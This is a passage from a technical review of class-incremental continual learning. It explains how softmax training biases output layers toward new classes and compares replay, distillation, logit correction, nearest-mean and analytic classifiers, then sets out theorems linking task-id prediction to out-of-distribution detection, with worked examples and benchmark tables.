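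Reinforcement learning does not always have the advantage. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also found that supervised fine-tuning forgets more, but showed in a simplified model that reinforcement learning can forget more if the initial output distribution has a single peak. According to *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), the outcome depends on how well the example answers suit the model. Answers written by a Qwen model caused much broader forgetting in a Gemma model than in another Qwen model. That second Qwen model even beat the reinforcement-trained models on one difficult science benchmark. *Mitigating Forgetting Between Supervised and Reinforcement Learning Yields Stronger Reasoners* (2025) reports that supervised training makes much larger weight changes, and suggests that these overwrite earlier learning. However, *RL's Razor* found only a weak link between weight change and forgetting,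 which is evidence against size alone as the explanation.

Forgetting can be concentrated in particular weights. Han, Song and Park (2026), in *A Deafening Silence*, continued training language models on Korean text while holding one group of weights fixed at a time. A language model's output layer has a row of weights for each token (a word or piece of a word), just as a classifier has one for each class. In five models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, freezing the output weights with the smallest typical gradients reduced forgetting by 31% to 51% without reducing what the models learned. These weights were mostly in rows for tokens that were rare in the new text. Freezing the same number of weights in the body of the network reduced forgetting by at most 12%.

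The gradients for an absent token are tiny but always push its score down. Adam, the usual training algorithm, divides each update by the typical size of that weight's gradient plus a small constant, so tiny but consistent gradients still produce almost full-sized steps. With a typical gradient of $10^{-7}$ and the usual constant of $10^{-8}$, the step is 91% of full size. Raising the constant to $10^{-4}$ cuts the step to 0.1% of full size. Han and colleagues raised the constant for the output layer alone, which removed 39% to 68% of the forgetting in seven of eight settings, with models of up to 12 billion parameters. In the eighth, a small model's training had collapsed.

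Old classes are in the same position as these absent tokens whenever a class-incremental learner trains without replay. But the pattern depends on the data. When the models trained on English instructions, whose vocabulary they already knew well, freezing the whole output layer removed at most 12% of the forgetting, while freezing the feed-forward layers removed 28% to 45%.

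## Why the output layer favours the newest classes

Like the scores of absent tokens in a language model, the scores of absent old classes fall because of the way softmax training works.

### How a cow photograph lowers the score for "cat"

Classifiers usually train on the cross-entropy loss, $L = -\log p(y \mid x)$, where $y$ is the correct class. Its derivative with respect to each logit is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_c} = p(c \mid x) - \mathbb{1}[c = y]$$

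where the last term is 1 for the correct class and 0 for every other class. Softmax probabilities are always positive, so the derivative is positive for every wrong class, and a gradient step lowers that class's logit. While the network trains on cows and horses, "cat" and "dog" are wrong answers for every sample, and no photograph of a cat or dog arrives to raise them again. The downward push weakens as the old classes' probabilities shrink, but it never reverses.

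The step also affects other inputs. Leaving out the constants $b_c$, a step on sample $x$ changes the logits of another input $x'$ by

$$\Delta z_c(x') = -\eta\,\bigl(p(c \mid x) - \mathbb{1}[c = y]\bigr)\,h(x)\cdot h(x')$$

The change in the "cat" logit is again an error multiplied by an overlap. Many networks end their feature extractor with a ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, so the overlap $h(x)\cdot h(x')$ can't be negative. In these networks, training on a cow photograph lowers the "cat" logit or leaves it unchanged for every input, including photographs of cats.

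An example network has two features. Its output rows are (2, 0) for "cat" and (0, 2) for "dog", and the new rows for "cow" and "horse" start at zero. A cow photograph has features (1, 1) and a cat photograph has features (2, 0.5). The table shows one training step on the cow photograph with a learning rate of 0.5.

| Class | Cow photograph: logit | Probability | Derivative | Cat photograph: logit before | Logit after |
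|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 2 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 4 | 3.45 |
| Dog | 2 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 1 | 0.45 |
| Cow | 0 | 0.06 | −0.94 | 0 | 1.18 |
| Horse | 0 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0 | −0.07 |

The probability of "cat" for the cat photograph falls from 0.92 to 0.85. After two more training steps on the same cow photograph, the cat photograph's logits are 2.68 for "cat" and 2.89 for "cow", and the network misclassifies it. The derivatives always sum to zero, so the new classes as a group gain exactly what the old classes lose.

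*Class-incremental learning* (2020), a survey, calls the result task-recency bias and shows that the output weights and constants are larger for the most recent tasks. This bias also shifts the energy score. In an extreme case from *iCaRL* (2016), Rebuffi, Kolesnikov and colleagues trained a network on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 in groups of ten, without any protection against forgetting, and by the end it predicted only the last ten classes.

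### Recency bias and missing comparisons

Recency bias means that the new classes' logits are too high across all inputs. A separate problem is that a network that learns cats in one task and cows in a later one never trains on both together. Cow photographs teach it to answer "cow" instead of "cat", but it can learn this by lowering the "cat" logit for every input, without learning how the animals differ.

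Training within a task doesn't determine how its logits compare with those of other tasks. Given that an image $x$ belongs to task 1, the probability of "cat" depends only on the difference $z_{\text{cat}}(x) - z_{\text{dog}}(x)$. Adding the same amount $s(x)$ to both logits leaves this probability unchanged, even if $s(x)$ varies between images. But $s(x)$ matters once "cat" has to compete with "cow", a class from another task. Corrections for recency bias shift or rescale all new logits in the same way for every input, so they can't correct for an $s(x)$ that varies between inputs.

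For example, suppose a network produces these logits after task 2:

| Photograph | Cat | Dog | Cow | Horse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 3 | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| Cow | 4 | 0 | 5 | 1 |

The network classifies both photographs correctly when it is given the task, but otherwise it labels both as cows. Both photographs have a "cow" logit of 5. That logit must fall below 3 for the cat to be classified correctly but stay above 4 for the cow, so no shared shift or scale can make both classifications correct.

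### The same methods with and without the task

These problems can greatly reduce a method's accuracy when the network is not given the task. *Three scenarios for continual learning* (van de Ven and Tolias, 2019) tested EWC on Split MNIST, which has five tasks of two digits each. Average accuracy over 20 runs was 98.6% when the network was given the task and 20.0% when it was not, about the same as if it recognised only the last two digits.

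In their 2022 comparison, van de Ven and colleagues repeated the test and added Split CIFAR-100, with ten tasks of ten classes. For Split CIFAR-100, they used fixed convolutional layers pretrained on CIFAR-10, whose classes do not overlap with those of CIFAR-100. The table gives final accuracy in per cent.

| Method | Split MNIST, task given | Split MNIST, task hidden | Split CIFAR-100, task given | Split CIFAR-100, task hidden |
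|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 84.3 | 19.9 | 61.4 | 7.7 |
| EWC | 99.1 | 20.6 | 76.3 | 8.2 |
| Learning without Forgetting | 99.6 | 21.9 | 78.6 | 25.6 |
| Replay of generated images | 99.5 | 90.4 | 71.4 | 9.7 |
| Replay of 100 stored images per class | 99.0 | 88.8 | 76.4 | 37.6 |
| One generative model per class | – | 93.8 | – | 46.8 |
| Joint training on all classes | 99.7 | 98.2 | 78.8 | 49.8 |

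Choosing among 100 classes is harder than choosing among ten, and even joint training loses 29 points on CIFAR-100 when the model is not told the task. It is therefore fairer to measure how far each method falls behind joint training. EWC and replay of stored images are both about 2.4 points behind when the model is told the task, but without that information replay is 12 points behind and EWC is 42 points behind.

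Van de Ven and colleagues suggest that penalties on weight or output changes fail because they offer no way to compare classes from different tasks. A network can learn to tell the digits 2 and 3 apart and remember how to tell 0 from 1, yet have no basis for telling 1 from 2. Replay allows that comparison during training, while the method with one generative model per class makes it at test time by checking which model fits the input best. The generative method came within three points of joint training on CIFAR-100, although it used extra parameters.

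The results for Learning without Forgetting call for caution because they depend heavily on implementation. Hidekel and Raviv's version reached 80.3% on Split MNIST when the model wasn't told the task, compared with 21.9% here. Results for replay of generated images also varied, falling to 9.7% on CIFAR-100, where realistic images are harder to generate than digits.

### Replay and the imbalance it leaves

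Replaying a cat photograph pushes the "cat" logit up, which new-class samples can't do. After the first cow step in the four-class example, a step of the same size on the cat photograph raises its "cat" logit by 0.33 and lowers its "cow" logit by 0.18. The network is now using examples of both classes to learn the difference between them.

A small buffer of old images still leaves the output layer biased towards new classes. If a network with a constant $b_c$ for each class trains to convergence, the average derivative of the loss with respect to each constant is zero, so the average probability the network assigns to each class equals that class's share of the training data. In a common CIFAR-100 test, the network learns 20 classes at a time and stores 2,000 old images. At the last step, it has 25 images for each of the 80 old classes and 500 for each of the 20 new ones, so new classes make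 up 83% of the training data but only 20% of the test data. By Bayes' rule, having 20 times as many samples raises a new class's logit by $\log 20 \approx 3.0$ relative to balanced data.

Trainers can give replayed samples more weight. In their generative replay experiments, van de Ven and Tolias gave the current task a weight of $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of tasks so far, and gave replay the remaining weight. But 25 photographs are less varied than 500, however much weight they get. In *Large Scale Incremental Learning*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2019) suggest that the few stored samples cover only a narrow region of feature space, so the classifier still favours new classes. Some methods save memory by storing features instead of images. Gupta and colleagues describe how such methods use the features to train only the output layer. However, Rebuffi and colleagues warn that stored features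 become outdated when the feature extractor changes.

### Distillation from the previous model

Distillation trains the new network to reproduce the old network's outputs for the old classes. Before learning task 2, the trainer saves a copy of the network and records its logits $\hat z_k(x)$ for the available images. The added loss is

$$L_d = -\sum_{k \in \text{old}} \hat\pi_k(x)\,\log \pi_k(x), \qquad \pi_k(x) = \frac{\exp(z_k(x)/T)}{\sum_{j \in \text{old}} \exp(z_j(x)/T)}$$

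and $\hat\pi_k$ has the same form with the saved logits. The temperature $T$, typically 2, softens the probabilities so that they reveal more about the wrong answers. If the saved logits are 4 for "cat" and 1 for "dog", the target for "cat" is 0.82 at a temperature of 2, compared with 0.95 at a temperature of 1.

The distillation loss is computed over only the old classes, so lowering every old logit by the same amount leaves it unchanged. Distillation therefore preserves the difference between the logits for two old classes, such as "cat" and "dog", but does not stop both from falling below the logit for a new class, such as "cow".

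Zhao, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Maintaining Discrimination and Fairness in Class Incremental Learning*, counted the resulting errors after five CIFAR-100 tasks of 20 classes, with 2,000 stored images. Of 8,000 test images from old classes, the network without distillation labelled 1,333 as the wrong old class and 4,027 as a new class. With distillation, these numbers were 1,012 and 4,314. Errors among old classes fell by 321, but total errors on old images fell by only 34. Some of those 321 images may have been mislabelled as new classes instead, so the counts alone don't prove that distillation helped the network tell old classes apart. Correcting the bias afterwards provides stronger evidence.

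### Correcting the new logits

Wu and colleagues proposed BiC (bias correction). It first trains the network with replay and distillation, but holds back a small validation set with the same number of images from each class. It then freezes the network and uses the validation set to learn two numbers, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Each new-class logit $z_k$ becomes $\alpha z_k + \beta$, and the old-class logits stay the same.

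In the same five-step CIFAR-100 setting, final accuracy rose from 40.3% to 56.7%. However, images held out for validation can't help train the features. Holding out 10% of the stored images worked best, and accuracy fell to 51.2% when the share was 40%.

Weight alignment (WA), the method of Zhao and colleagues, needs no validation set. They found that the output rows for new classes were much longer than those for old classes, although the rows had similar lengths after the first task. WA multiplies every new-class logit by

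$$\gamma = \frac{\text{mean length of old rows}}{\text{mean length of new rows}}$$

If the old rows have a mean length of 1.5 and the new ones 2.5, $\gamma$ is 0.6. For a photograph with logits of 4 for "cat" and 5 for "cow", the correction lowers the "cow" logit to 3, and the network predicts "cat". Row length is only a rough guide to how high the logits are, since large negative weights make a row longer but lower its logits when features are non-negative. Preventing negative weights during training improved WA's results.

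| Training | Without WA | With WA |
|---|---|---|
| Replay only | 43.3% | 50.8% |
| Replay and distillation | 42.9% | 59.2% |

Distillation made no improvement on its own but added 8.4 points once WA had reduced the recency bias. This supports the claim that distillation preserves useful distinctions between old classes, which inflated logits for the new classes otherwise hide. On ImageNet with 1,000 classes, final top-five accuracy was 81.1% for WA, 73.2% for BiC and 89.1% for joint training. On a 100-class subset, BiC was slightly ahead of WA, with 84.4% against 84.1%.

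Wu and colleagues also measured how much accuracy logit correction fails to recover. They froze the features of the network that scored 40.3% and retrained only its output layer on all the original data, including old images that a real learner would no longer have. Accuracy rose to 60.9%. Zhao and colleagues report 70.1% for joint training with the same kind of network. Logit correction, which has two parameters, recovered 16 of the roughly 30 points lost, and retraining the output layer on all the data recovered another 4. The remaining 9 or so were lost because the features don't separate the classes well enough. This breakdown is approximate because the figures come from two implementations.

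Other methods make the missing comparison during training. In *Class Incremental Learning with Task-Specific Batch Normalization and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Zhou, Xie and colleagues (2024) gave each task its own output layer with an extra "unknown" class, and trained that class on samples from other tasks. The system picks the task with the lowest "unknown" probability. This is an example of the link between task-id prediction and OOD detection, which Kim and colleagues had already stated as a theorem.

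### Classifying by the nearest class mean

iCaRL avoids biased output rows by not using them for classification. It works in three steps:

1. The network trains on new images and a small set of stored ones, with distillation for the old classes.
2. For each new class, the method stores images one at a time, always choosing the one that brings the average features of the stored set closest to the class's mean. When space runs short, it discards the images it chose last.
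3. To classify an input, it computes the mean features of each class's stored images, scales all vectors to length 1 and picks the class with the nearest mean.

The class means are computed with the current feature extractor, so they change with the features, whereas an old output row stays tuned to earlier features. The means have equal lengths, so a class can't be chosen merely for having a larger output row. The method also compares cats with cows directly at test time.

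Rebuffi and colleagues tested these choices on CIFAR-100 with 2,000 stored images. When classes arrived ten at a time, accuracy averaged over all stages was 64.1% with nearest means and 59.3% with the same network's own outputs. When they arrived two at a time, the figures were 57.0% and 36.6%, but a network trained without distillation also scored 57.0% using its own outputs. The large gap with two classes at a time therefore came from combining distillation with biased outputs, which fits the blind spot in the distillation loss.

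Stored images gave almost the same means as the complete data. Computing the means from every training image raised the ten-class result only to 64.5%. But this method depends on the features. If cats and cows overlap in feature space, their means will be close together and many photographs will be assigned to the wrong class.

### An output layer that gives the same answer in any order

If the feature extractor never changes, a learner can compute the output layer exactly from running sums. *RanPAC* (McDonnell, Gong and colleagues, 2023) did this with a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21K, a set of about 14 million photographs. The transformer turns each image into 768 features. A fixed random matrix expands these to 10,000, and a ReLU lets a linear classifier use combinations of features. Without the ReLU, the expansion gave no benefit.

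Let $h_n$ be the expanded features of training image $n$, and let $y_n$ be its label as a list with 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere. Ridge regression chooses output weights $V$ that minimise

$$\sum_n \|V^\top h_n - y_n\|^2 + \lambda\|V\|^2$$

where $\lambda$ penalises large weights. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$V = (G + \lambda I)^{-1} C, \qquad G = \sum_n h_n h_n^\top, \qquad C = \sum_n h_n y_n^\top$$

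Both $G$ and $C$ are sums with one term per image. A learner can add the terms from task 1, delete the images, and later add the terms from task 2. The order of addition doesn't affect the totals, so after the last task $V$ is exactly what joint ridge regression on all the images would give, if the features and $\lambda$ are the same. When a new class appears, $C$ gains a column. Old images add zeros to that column because they are not examples of the new class, but they still count as evidence against it through $G$.

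An example with three images shows how the sums supply the missing comparison. Task 1 has a cat with features (2, 0) and a dog with features (0, 2), and task 2 has a cow with features (2, 2). With $\lambda = 1$:

| | After task 1 | After task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| $G$ | [[4, 0], [0, 4]] | [[8, 4], [4, 8]] |
| Weights for "cat" | (0.40, 0) | (0.28, −0.12) |
| Weights for "dog" | (0, 0.40) | (−0.12, 0.28) |
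| Weights for "cow" | – | (0.15, 0.15) |
| Cow photograph's score for "cat" | 0.80 | 0.31 |
| Cow photograph's score for "cow" | – | 0.62 |

Training on the cow changes the weights for "cat" even though the cat photograph is gone. The second feature now counts against "cat", because cows have it and the cat did not. The cat photograph still scores highest for "cat", at 0.55 against 0.31 for "cow". A gradient step on the cow would also have lowered the score for "cat", but without using the information in $G$ about where the old images lie.

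McDonnell and colleagues also trained small added modules in the transformer on the first task, then froze them. The sums computed afterwards do not depend on order, but a different first task would produce different features. The table compares the method's final accuracy with that of simpler nearest-mean classification and of joint training of the entire network.

| Dataset | Nearest mean | RanPAC | Joint fine-tuning |
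|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 83.4% | 92.2% | 93.8% |
| CUB (bird species) | 85.1% | 90.3% | 90.5% |
| ImageNet-R (artistic images) | 61.2% | 78.1% | 86.6% |
| Cars | 37.7% | 77.7% | 86.9% |

The remaining errors have causes other than forgetting in the output layer. Frozen features may not separate unfamiliar or very similar classes, which would explain the large gaps on ImageNet-R and Cars. A linear classifier can also misclassify images that a more flexible one would get right. Even without forgetting, accuracy usually falls as the number of classes grows. The approach also depends on a good pretrained network, and McDonnell and colleagues do not expect it to work as well for networks trained from scratch.

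### Accuracy with pretrained networks in 2025 and 2026

Later methods have narrowed the gap to joint training. Momeni, Xiao and Liu (2025), in *AnaCP*, adapt the features as tasks arrive without gradient training, so they avoid the forgetting that gradient updates cause. They report matching the accuracy of joint training. *Advancing Analytic Class-Incremental Learning through Vision-Language Calibration* (2026) reports higher accuracy than RanPAC on eight benchmarks, with equivalent pretrained networks and a matched computing budget.

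On CIFAR-100 in ten tasks, *Miles* (2026) reports an average accuracy of 93.9% and forgetting of 3.1%. The runner-up was only 0.9 points behind in accuracy, so this benchmark does little to distinguish the best methods. On the harder ImageNet-R, *Dually Constrained Parameter Projection for Continual Learning* (2026) reports matching joint training. However, an older method had higher final accuracy when the network was pretrained with DINO, a self-supervised method, so rankings depend partly on pretraining.

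Whether a method "matches joint training" also depends on the baseline. On ImageNet-R, McDonnell and colleagues measured 72.0% accuracy for joint training of only a linear output layer and 86.6% for joint training of the whole network. RanPAC scores above the first baseline but well below the second.

Another problem is that the pretrained network may already have learned the supposedly new classes. *One Adapter for All* (2026) tests a network pretrained on ImageNet-21K using ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A, two common benchmarks that it describes as derived from ImageNet. ImageNet's classes also overlap with CIFAR's. According to *Advancing Prompt-Based Methods for Replay-Independent General Continual Learning* (2025), researchers led by Kim in 2022 removed 389 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes because they were similar or identical to classes in CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or Tiny-ImageNet, and pretrained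 a network on the other 611.

Pretraining data can share classes with a test set without containing any of its images. *A Dataset is Worth 1 MB* (2026) searched ImageNet-21K for duplicates and found none of CIFAR-10's 60,000 images and only two of CUB's 11,788, neither in the test set. But a network that has trained on thousands of other cat photographs already has features for cats, even if every test image is new. *CI-CBM* (2026) likewise questions whether ImageNet-pretrained models encounter anything truly novel in these tests.

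High accuracy with these networks is therefore good evidence that a method can add classes to the output layer without losing old ones, but weaker evidence that it can learn features for unfamiliar classes. Pretraining the same network with and without the overlapping classes, on equal amounts of data, would show how much of the accuracy depends on having seen those classes before.

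## Why telling tasks apart requires detecting unfamiliar inputs

A class-incremental classifier can choose the wrong task, or it can choose the right task and then the wrong class within it. In *A Theoretical Study on Solving Continual Learning*, Kim, Xiao and colleagues (2022) showed mathematically how these errors combine. They also proved that a model that chooses tasks well must contain, for each task, an out-of-distribution (OOD) detector that rejects inputs from the other tasks.

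### Class probability as a product

Let $P(k,j \mid x)$ be the probability that a model assigns to class $j$ of task $k$ for input $x$. It factorises as

$$P(k,j \mid x) = P(j \mid x,k)\,P(k \mid x)$$

where $P(j \mid x,k)$ is the within-task probability and $P(k \mid x)$ is the task-id probability. The probability of "cat", for example, is the probability that the photograph shows an animal from task 1, multiplied by the probability that an animal from task 1 in this photograph is a cat.

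The derivation assumes that neither tasks nor classes overlap, so every input belongs to exactly one class of one task. A photograph of a cat beside a cow would break this assumption. Two batches of data may still share a class. If both contain dogs, Kim and colleagues count the dogs in the later batch as extra data for the task that introduced the dog class.

Any softmax classifier has this factorisation, even if it never predicts a task explicitly. The earlier example network gave a cat photograph logits of 3 for "cat", 1 for "dog", 5 for "cow" and 2 for "horse", so its probability for "cat" is 0.11. The probabilities of "cat" and "dog" add up to 0.13 for task 1, and "cat" accounts for 0.88 of that. The network can still tell that the photograph shows a cat when choosing between the classes of task 1, and almost all of the error comes from choosing the wrong task.

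Taking negative logarithms turns the product into a sum of cross-entropy losses:

$$L_{\text{class}} = L_{\text{within}} + L_{\text{task}}$$

For the cat photograph, this is 2.19 = 0.13 + 2.06. Theorem 1 follows directly. If the within-task loss is at most $\varepsilon$ and the task-id loss is at most $\delta$, the class loss is at most $\varepsilon + \delta$. The bound holds whether the two predictions come from joint or separate training. However, joint training can change both losses at once, and researchers disagree about how independent the two errors are in practice.

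### From task prediction to detectors and back

Suppose each task has its own detector, which outputs a probability $D_k(x)$ that the input belongs to task $k$. Its loss is

$$L_k(x) = \begin{cases} -\log D_k(x) & \text{if } x \text{ belongs to task } k\\ -\log\,(1 - D_k(x)) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Task-id probabilities must sum to one, but detector outputs need not, so several detectors can accept the same photograph, or all of them can reject it.

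Theorem 2 links task-id prediction and the detection of unfamiliar inputs in both directions. Setting $D_k(x)$ to $P(k \mid x)$ turns a task-id predictor into a set of detectors, none of which has a loss greater than the task-id loss. For the correct task, the two losses are equal. For any other task, the detector's loss is the same or smaller, because the probability that the input belongs elsewhere includes the entire probability of the correct task. If a cat photograph has a probability of 0.90 for the correct task and 0.07 and 0.03 for the other two, the task-id loss is 0.105 and the three detector losses are 0.105, 0.073 and 0.030.

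Detectors also supply a task-id predictor, after dividing each output by the sum of all outputs. If detector $k$ has a loss of at most $\delta_k$, the correct task's detector outputs at least $e^{-\delta_c}$, where $c$ is the correct task, and every other detector outputs at most $1 - e^{-\delta_k}$. The resulting bound is

$$L_{\text{task}} \le e^{\delta_c} \sum_{k=1}^{T} \left(1 - e^{-\delta_k}\right)$$

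When the detector losses are small, the right-hand side is close to their sum. Theorem 3 adds the within-task loss to give a bound for the whole classifier:

$$L_{\text{class}} \le \varepsilon + e^{\delta_c} \sum_{k=1}^{T} \left(1 - e^{-\delta_k}\right)$$

### The combined bound in numbers

If every detector has the same loss limit $\delta$, the bound simplifies to $\varepsilon + T(e^{\delta} - 1)$. With a detector loss of 0.05, a within-task loss of 0.1 and five tasks, the class loss is at most 0.1 + 5 × 0.0513 = 0.36. The correct class therefore has a probability of at least $e^{-0.36}$, or 0.70. With 50 tasks and the same losses, the guaranteed probability falls to 0.07.

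The proof's approximations make this guarantee lower than necessary. A loss of 0.05 means the correct detector outputs at least 0.951 and each of the others at most 0.049. Normalising these values for five tasks gives the correct task a probability of at least 0.951/(0.951 + 4 × 0.049) = 0.83. Multiplying this by the within-task probability, which is at least 0.905, gives the correct class a probability of at least 0.75.

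| Tasks | Upper bound on class loss | Guaranteed probability of the correct class | Lowest probability after normalising the detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.36 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.62 |
| 20 | 1.13 | 0.32 | 0.46 |
| 50 | 2.66 | 0.07 | 0.26 |

A probability of 0.26 is still enough to pick the right class here, because no competing class can exceed 0.03. So a weak guarantee for 50 tasks doesn't imply low accuracy.

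But the calculation requires every detector to perform well on the same input, which a low average loss doesn't ensure. Suppose each detector wrongly accepts 5% of inputs from other tasks, and these mistakes are independent. With five tasks, the four detectors for the other tasks all reject an input 81% of the time, but with 50 tasks, the other 49 all reject it only 8% of the time.

### What an accurate classifier implies

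Conversely, Theorem 4 shows that if a model's class loss is at most $\eta$, it has a within-task predictor, a task-id predictor and a detector for each task, all with losses of at most $\eta$. The within-task and task-id losses add up to the class loss and can't be negative, so neither can exceed it. Adding the class probabilities within each task gives the task-id probabilities, which also serve as detectors. Kim and colleagues conclude that good within-task prediction and good detection are both necessary and sufficient for good class-incremental learning.

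The theorem proves only that a good detector exists, and that detector uses the outputs for every task. A particular familiarity score can still fail. In the example below, a network classifies both photographs correctly:

| Photograph | Cat | Dog | Cow | Horse | Energy score from task 1's logits | Task 1's total softmax probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 6 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 6.02 | 0.991 |
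| Cow | 7 | 3 | 12 | 1 | 7.02 | 0.007 |

The total softmax probability separates the two photographs almost perfectly, but the energy score computed from only the "cat" and "dog" logits ranks the cow as more familiar to task 1 than the cat.

The theorems also describe a finished model, regardless of how it was trained. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their theory "gives no guidance on how to do it". The formulas have no separate term for forgetting, which appears only through higher losses, for instance when later training damages an old detector. The order of training also makes detection harder. The final classifier needs a task 1 detector that rejects cows and trucks, but the network learns task 1 before it has seen either. Unless the trainer updates that detector later, it must reject these future-class unknowns without having trained on them.

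### Inputs from outside every task

The theorems so far cover only closed-world detection, which distinguishes between learned tasks. Open-world detection includes this but must also recognize inputs that belong to none of those tasks. After two tasks, even a perfect class-incremental classifier has task-id probabilities that sum to one. If these probabilities serve as detectors, at least one must give a photograph of a truck a probability of 0.5 or more, even if neither task included trucks.

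In *Open-World Continual Learning*, Kim and colleagues extend the theory by adding a pseudo-task with a single class, "unknown". Its unnormalised score is the product of the probabilities that each detector assigns to rejection:

$$U(x) = \prod_{k=1}^{T}\,(1 - D_k(x)), \qquad P(\text{unknown} \mid x) = \frac{U(x)}{\sum_k D_k(x) + U(x)}$$

The probability of task $k$ becomes $D_k(x)$ divided by the same denominator. All four theorems have counterparts in this setting, in which the detector losses must also be low on unknown inputs.

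The extra option slightly lowers the probability of the correct task for known inputs. With five tasks and a loss of 0.05 for every detector, it falls from 0.83 to 0.80. For an unknown input, the bound on the loss is

$$L_{\text{task}} \le \left(\prod_{k=1}^{T} e^{\delta_k}\right) \sum_{k=1}^{T} \left(1 - e^{-\delta_k}\right)$$

The product makes this bound grow exponentially with the number of tasks, whereas the bound for known inputs grows roughly linearly. With five tasks, the formula guarantees a probability of at least 0.73 for "unknown", and normalising gives 0.76. With 50 tasks, the guarantee is practically zero and normalising gives 0.033, which is still higher than the 0.019 for each individual task. From 61 tasks onwards, the rule assigns the input to a known task, even though every detector gives it only a 5% chance of belonging to its task.

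### Is class-incremental learning possible in principle?

The bounds don't show that any algorithm can achieve low losses when the tasks arrive one at a time. Kim, Xiao and colleagues (2023) studied whether one can in *Learnability and Algorithm for Continual Learning*. They define a problem as learnable if there is an algorithm whose expected error, for any sequence of non-overlapping tasks from a given set, approaches the best achievable error as the number of samples grows.

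They show with a counterexample that learning each new task well is not enough. They squeeze every class score to between 0 and 1, then add the task's number. Scores for task 3 then lie between 3 and 4, above every score for tasks 1 and 2. The ranking of classes within the newest task stays the same, so performance on that task doesn't suffer. But the classifier never predicts an old class, however much data it is trained on, which is the most extreme form of the output layer's recency bias.

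The positive result requires each task's model to reject unknown inputs as well as classify its own. The combined classifier applies these models in order and returns the prediction of the first one that accepts the input, or outputs "unknown" if none does. If each model is learnable, so is the combined classifier, but with a larger error bound. When the tasks are equally common, the bound is multiplied by the number of tasks, so a bound of 0.02 for each of ten tasks becomes 0.2 overall.

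The order of the tasks also matters when they have different amounts of data. If one task has 90% of the data and the other has 10%, the multiplier is 1.1 when the larger task comes first and 10 when the smaller task comes first. Kim and colleagues show that treating replayed samples from old tasks as unknown inputs gives a classifier that doesn't depend on the order.

The proof assumes that new learning does not damage old models and that OOD detection is learnable, which are the two hardest parts of the problem. The second assumption relies on a 2022 proof by Fang and colleagues that holds under a compatibility condition. The proof also assumes that the network could in principle reach zero error, that the combined loss never exceeds the sum of the individual models' losses, and that tasks have clear boundaries. It shows that these conditions are sufficient for class-incremental learning,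 but not how many samples the learning needs or whether a small replay buffer is enough.

### Combining protected subnetworks with OOD detection

Some task-incremental methods nearly satisfy the no-forgetting assumption. HAT (hard attention to the task) learns a mask that selects neurons for each task, then blocks updates to weights between neurons that earlier tasks use. SupSup keeps a network's initial weights fixed and learns which of them each task should use.

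Kim and colleagues replaced the usual training in both methods with CSI (contrasting shifted instances), an OOD detection method. CSI rotates each image by 90°, 180° and 270° and treats every rotation as a separate class. A contrastive loss then pulls images of the same class together in feature space and pushes images of different classes apart, including rotated copies of the same image. This trains the network on unfamiliar-looking inputs without using data from other tasks. At test time, the system runs the image through every task's subnetwork and chooses the class with the highest output, so the task doesn't need to be specified.

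The table shows final accuracy in per cent when the task is hidden, averaged over five runs. The networks had no pretraining. DER++ is a replay method, while the others store no old images.

| Method | CIFAR-10, 5 tasks | CIFAR-100, 10 tasks | CIFAR-100, 20 tasks | Tiny-ImageNet, 5 tasks | Tiny-ImageNet, 10 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAT | 62.7 | 41.1 | 25.6 | 38.5 | 29.8 |
| SupSup | 62.4 | 44.6 | 34.7 | 41.8 | 36.5 |
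| DER++ | 66.0 | 53.7 | 46.6 | 35.8 | 30.5 |
| HAT+CSI | 87.8 | 63.3 | 54.6 | 45.7 | 47.1 |
| Sup+CSI | 86.0 | 65.1 | 60.2 | 48.9 | 45.7 |

Better detection doesn't explain the whole gain, because within-task accuracy also rose, from 84.0% for HAT to 92.0% for HAT+CSI on CIFAR-100 in ten tasks. If the correct class has the highest output across all tasks, it must also have the highest output within its own task. The share of correct within-task answers that remained correct when the task was hidden was therefore 49% for HAT (41.1/84.0) and 69% for HAT+CSI. Had the share stayed at 49%, the higher within-task accuracy would have raised overall accuracy only to about 45%, so about 18 of the 22 points gained came from choosing the task better.

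CSI also uses much heavier data augmentation than the competing methods. When Kim and colleagues applied the same augmentation to three strong replay methods, their average accuracy fell, with DER++ dropping from 46.5% to 18.4%. Kim and colleagues suggest that the additional updates caused more forgetting, which HAT and SupSup prevent. Augmentation alone therefore can't explain the results, although this test doesn't separate CSI's effect on detection from its other effects on the features.

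The advantage was also smaller on easy data. On Split MNIST, HAT+CSI scored 94.4% and Sup+CSI only 80.7%, while iCaRL reached 96.0%.

### Good detectors with incompatible scales

A system can choose the wrong task even when each task's detector perfectly separates its own inputs from others. Suppose task 1's detector gives scores of 10 to 12 to its own inputs and 6 to 8 to others, and task 2's detector gives 3 to 5 to its own and 0 to 2 to others. Both have an AUROC of 1. But an input from task 2 scores at least 6 for task 1 and at most 5 for task 2, so the system assigns it to task 1. AUROC doesn't reflect this error because it only compares scores from the same detector, while task-id prediction requires comparing scores from different detectors on the same input.

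Kim and colleagues therefore used a small buffer to learn a scale and a shift for each task's outputs, much as BiC does for new classes. For HAT+CSI, this raised accuracy from 54.6% to 58.0% on CIFAR-100 split into 20 tasks, and from 45.7% to 51.7% on Tiny-ImageNet split into five. On CIFAR-10, the gain was only 0.2 points.

The same problem complicates the evidence that better detection improves accuracy. One test applied ODIN to 13 trained continual learning methods. ODIN rescales a network's outputs and slightly alters each input to improve out-of-distribution detection without retraining. On CIFAR-100 split into ten tasks, AUROC and accuracy moved in the same direction for 12 of the 13 methods. The exception was Learning without Forgetting, whose AUROC fell from 0.883 to 0.871 while its accuracy rose from 45.3% to 51.8%. The researchers attribute this to the method's strong bias towards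 recent tasks, which the rescaling reduced.

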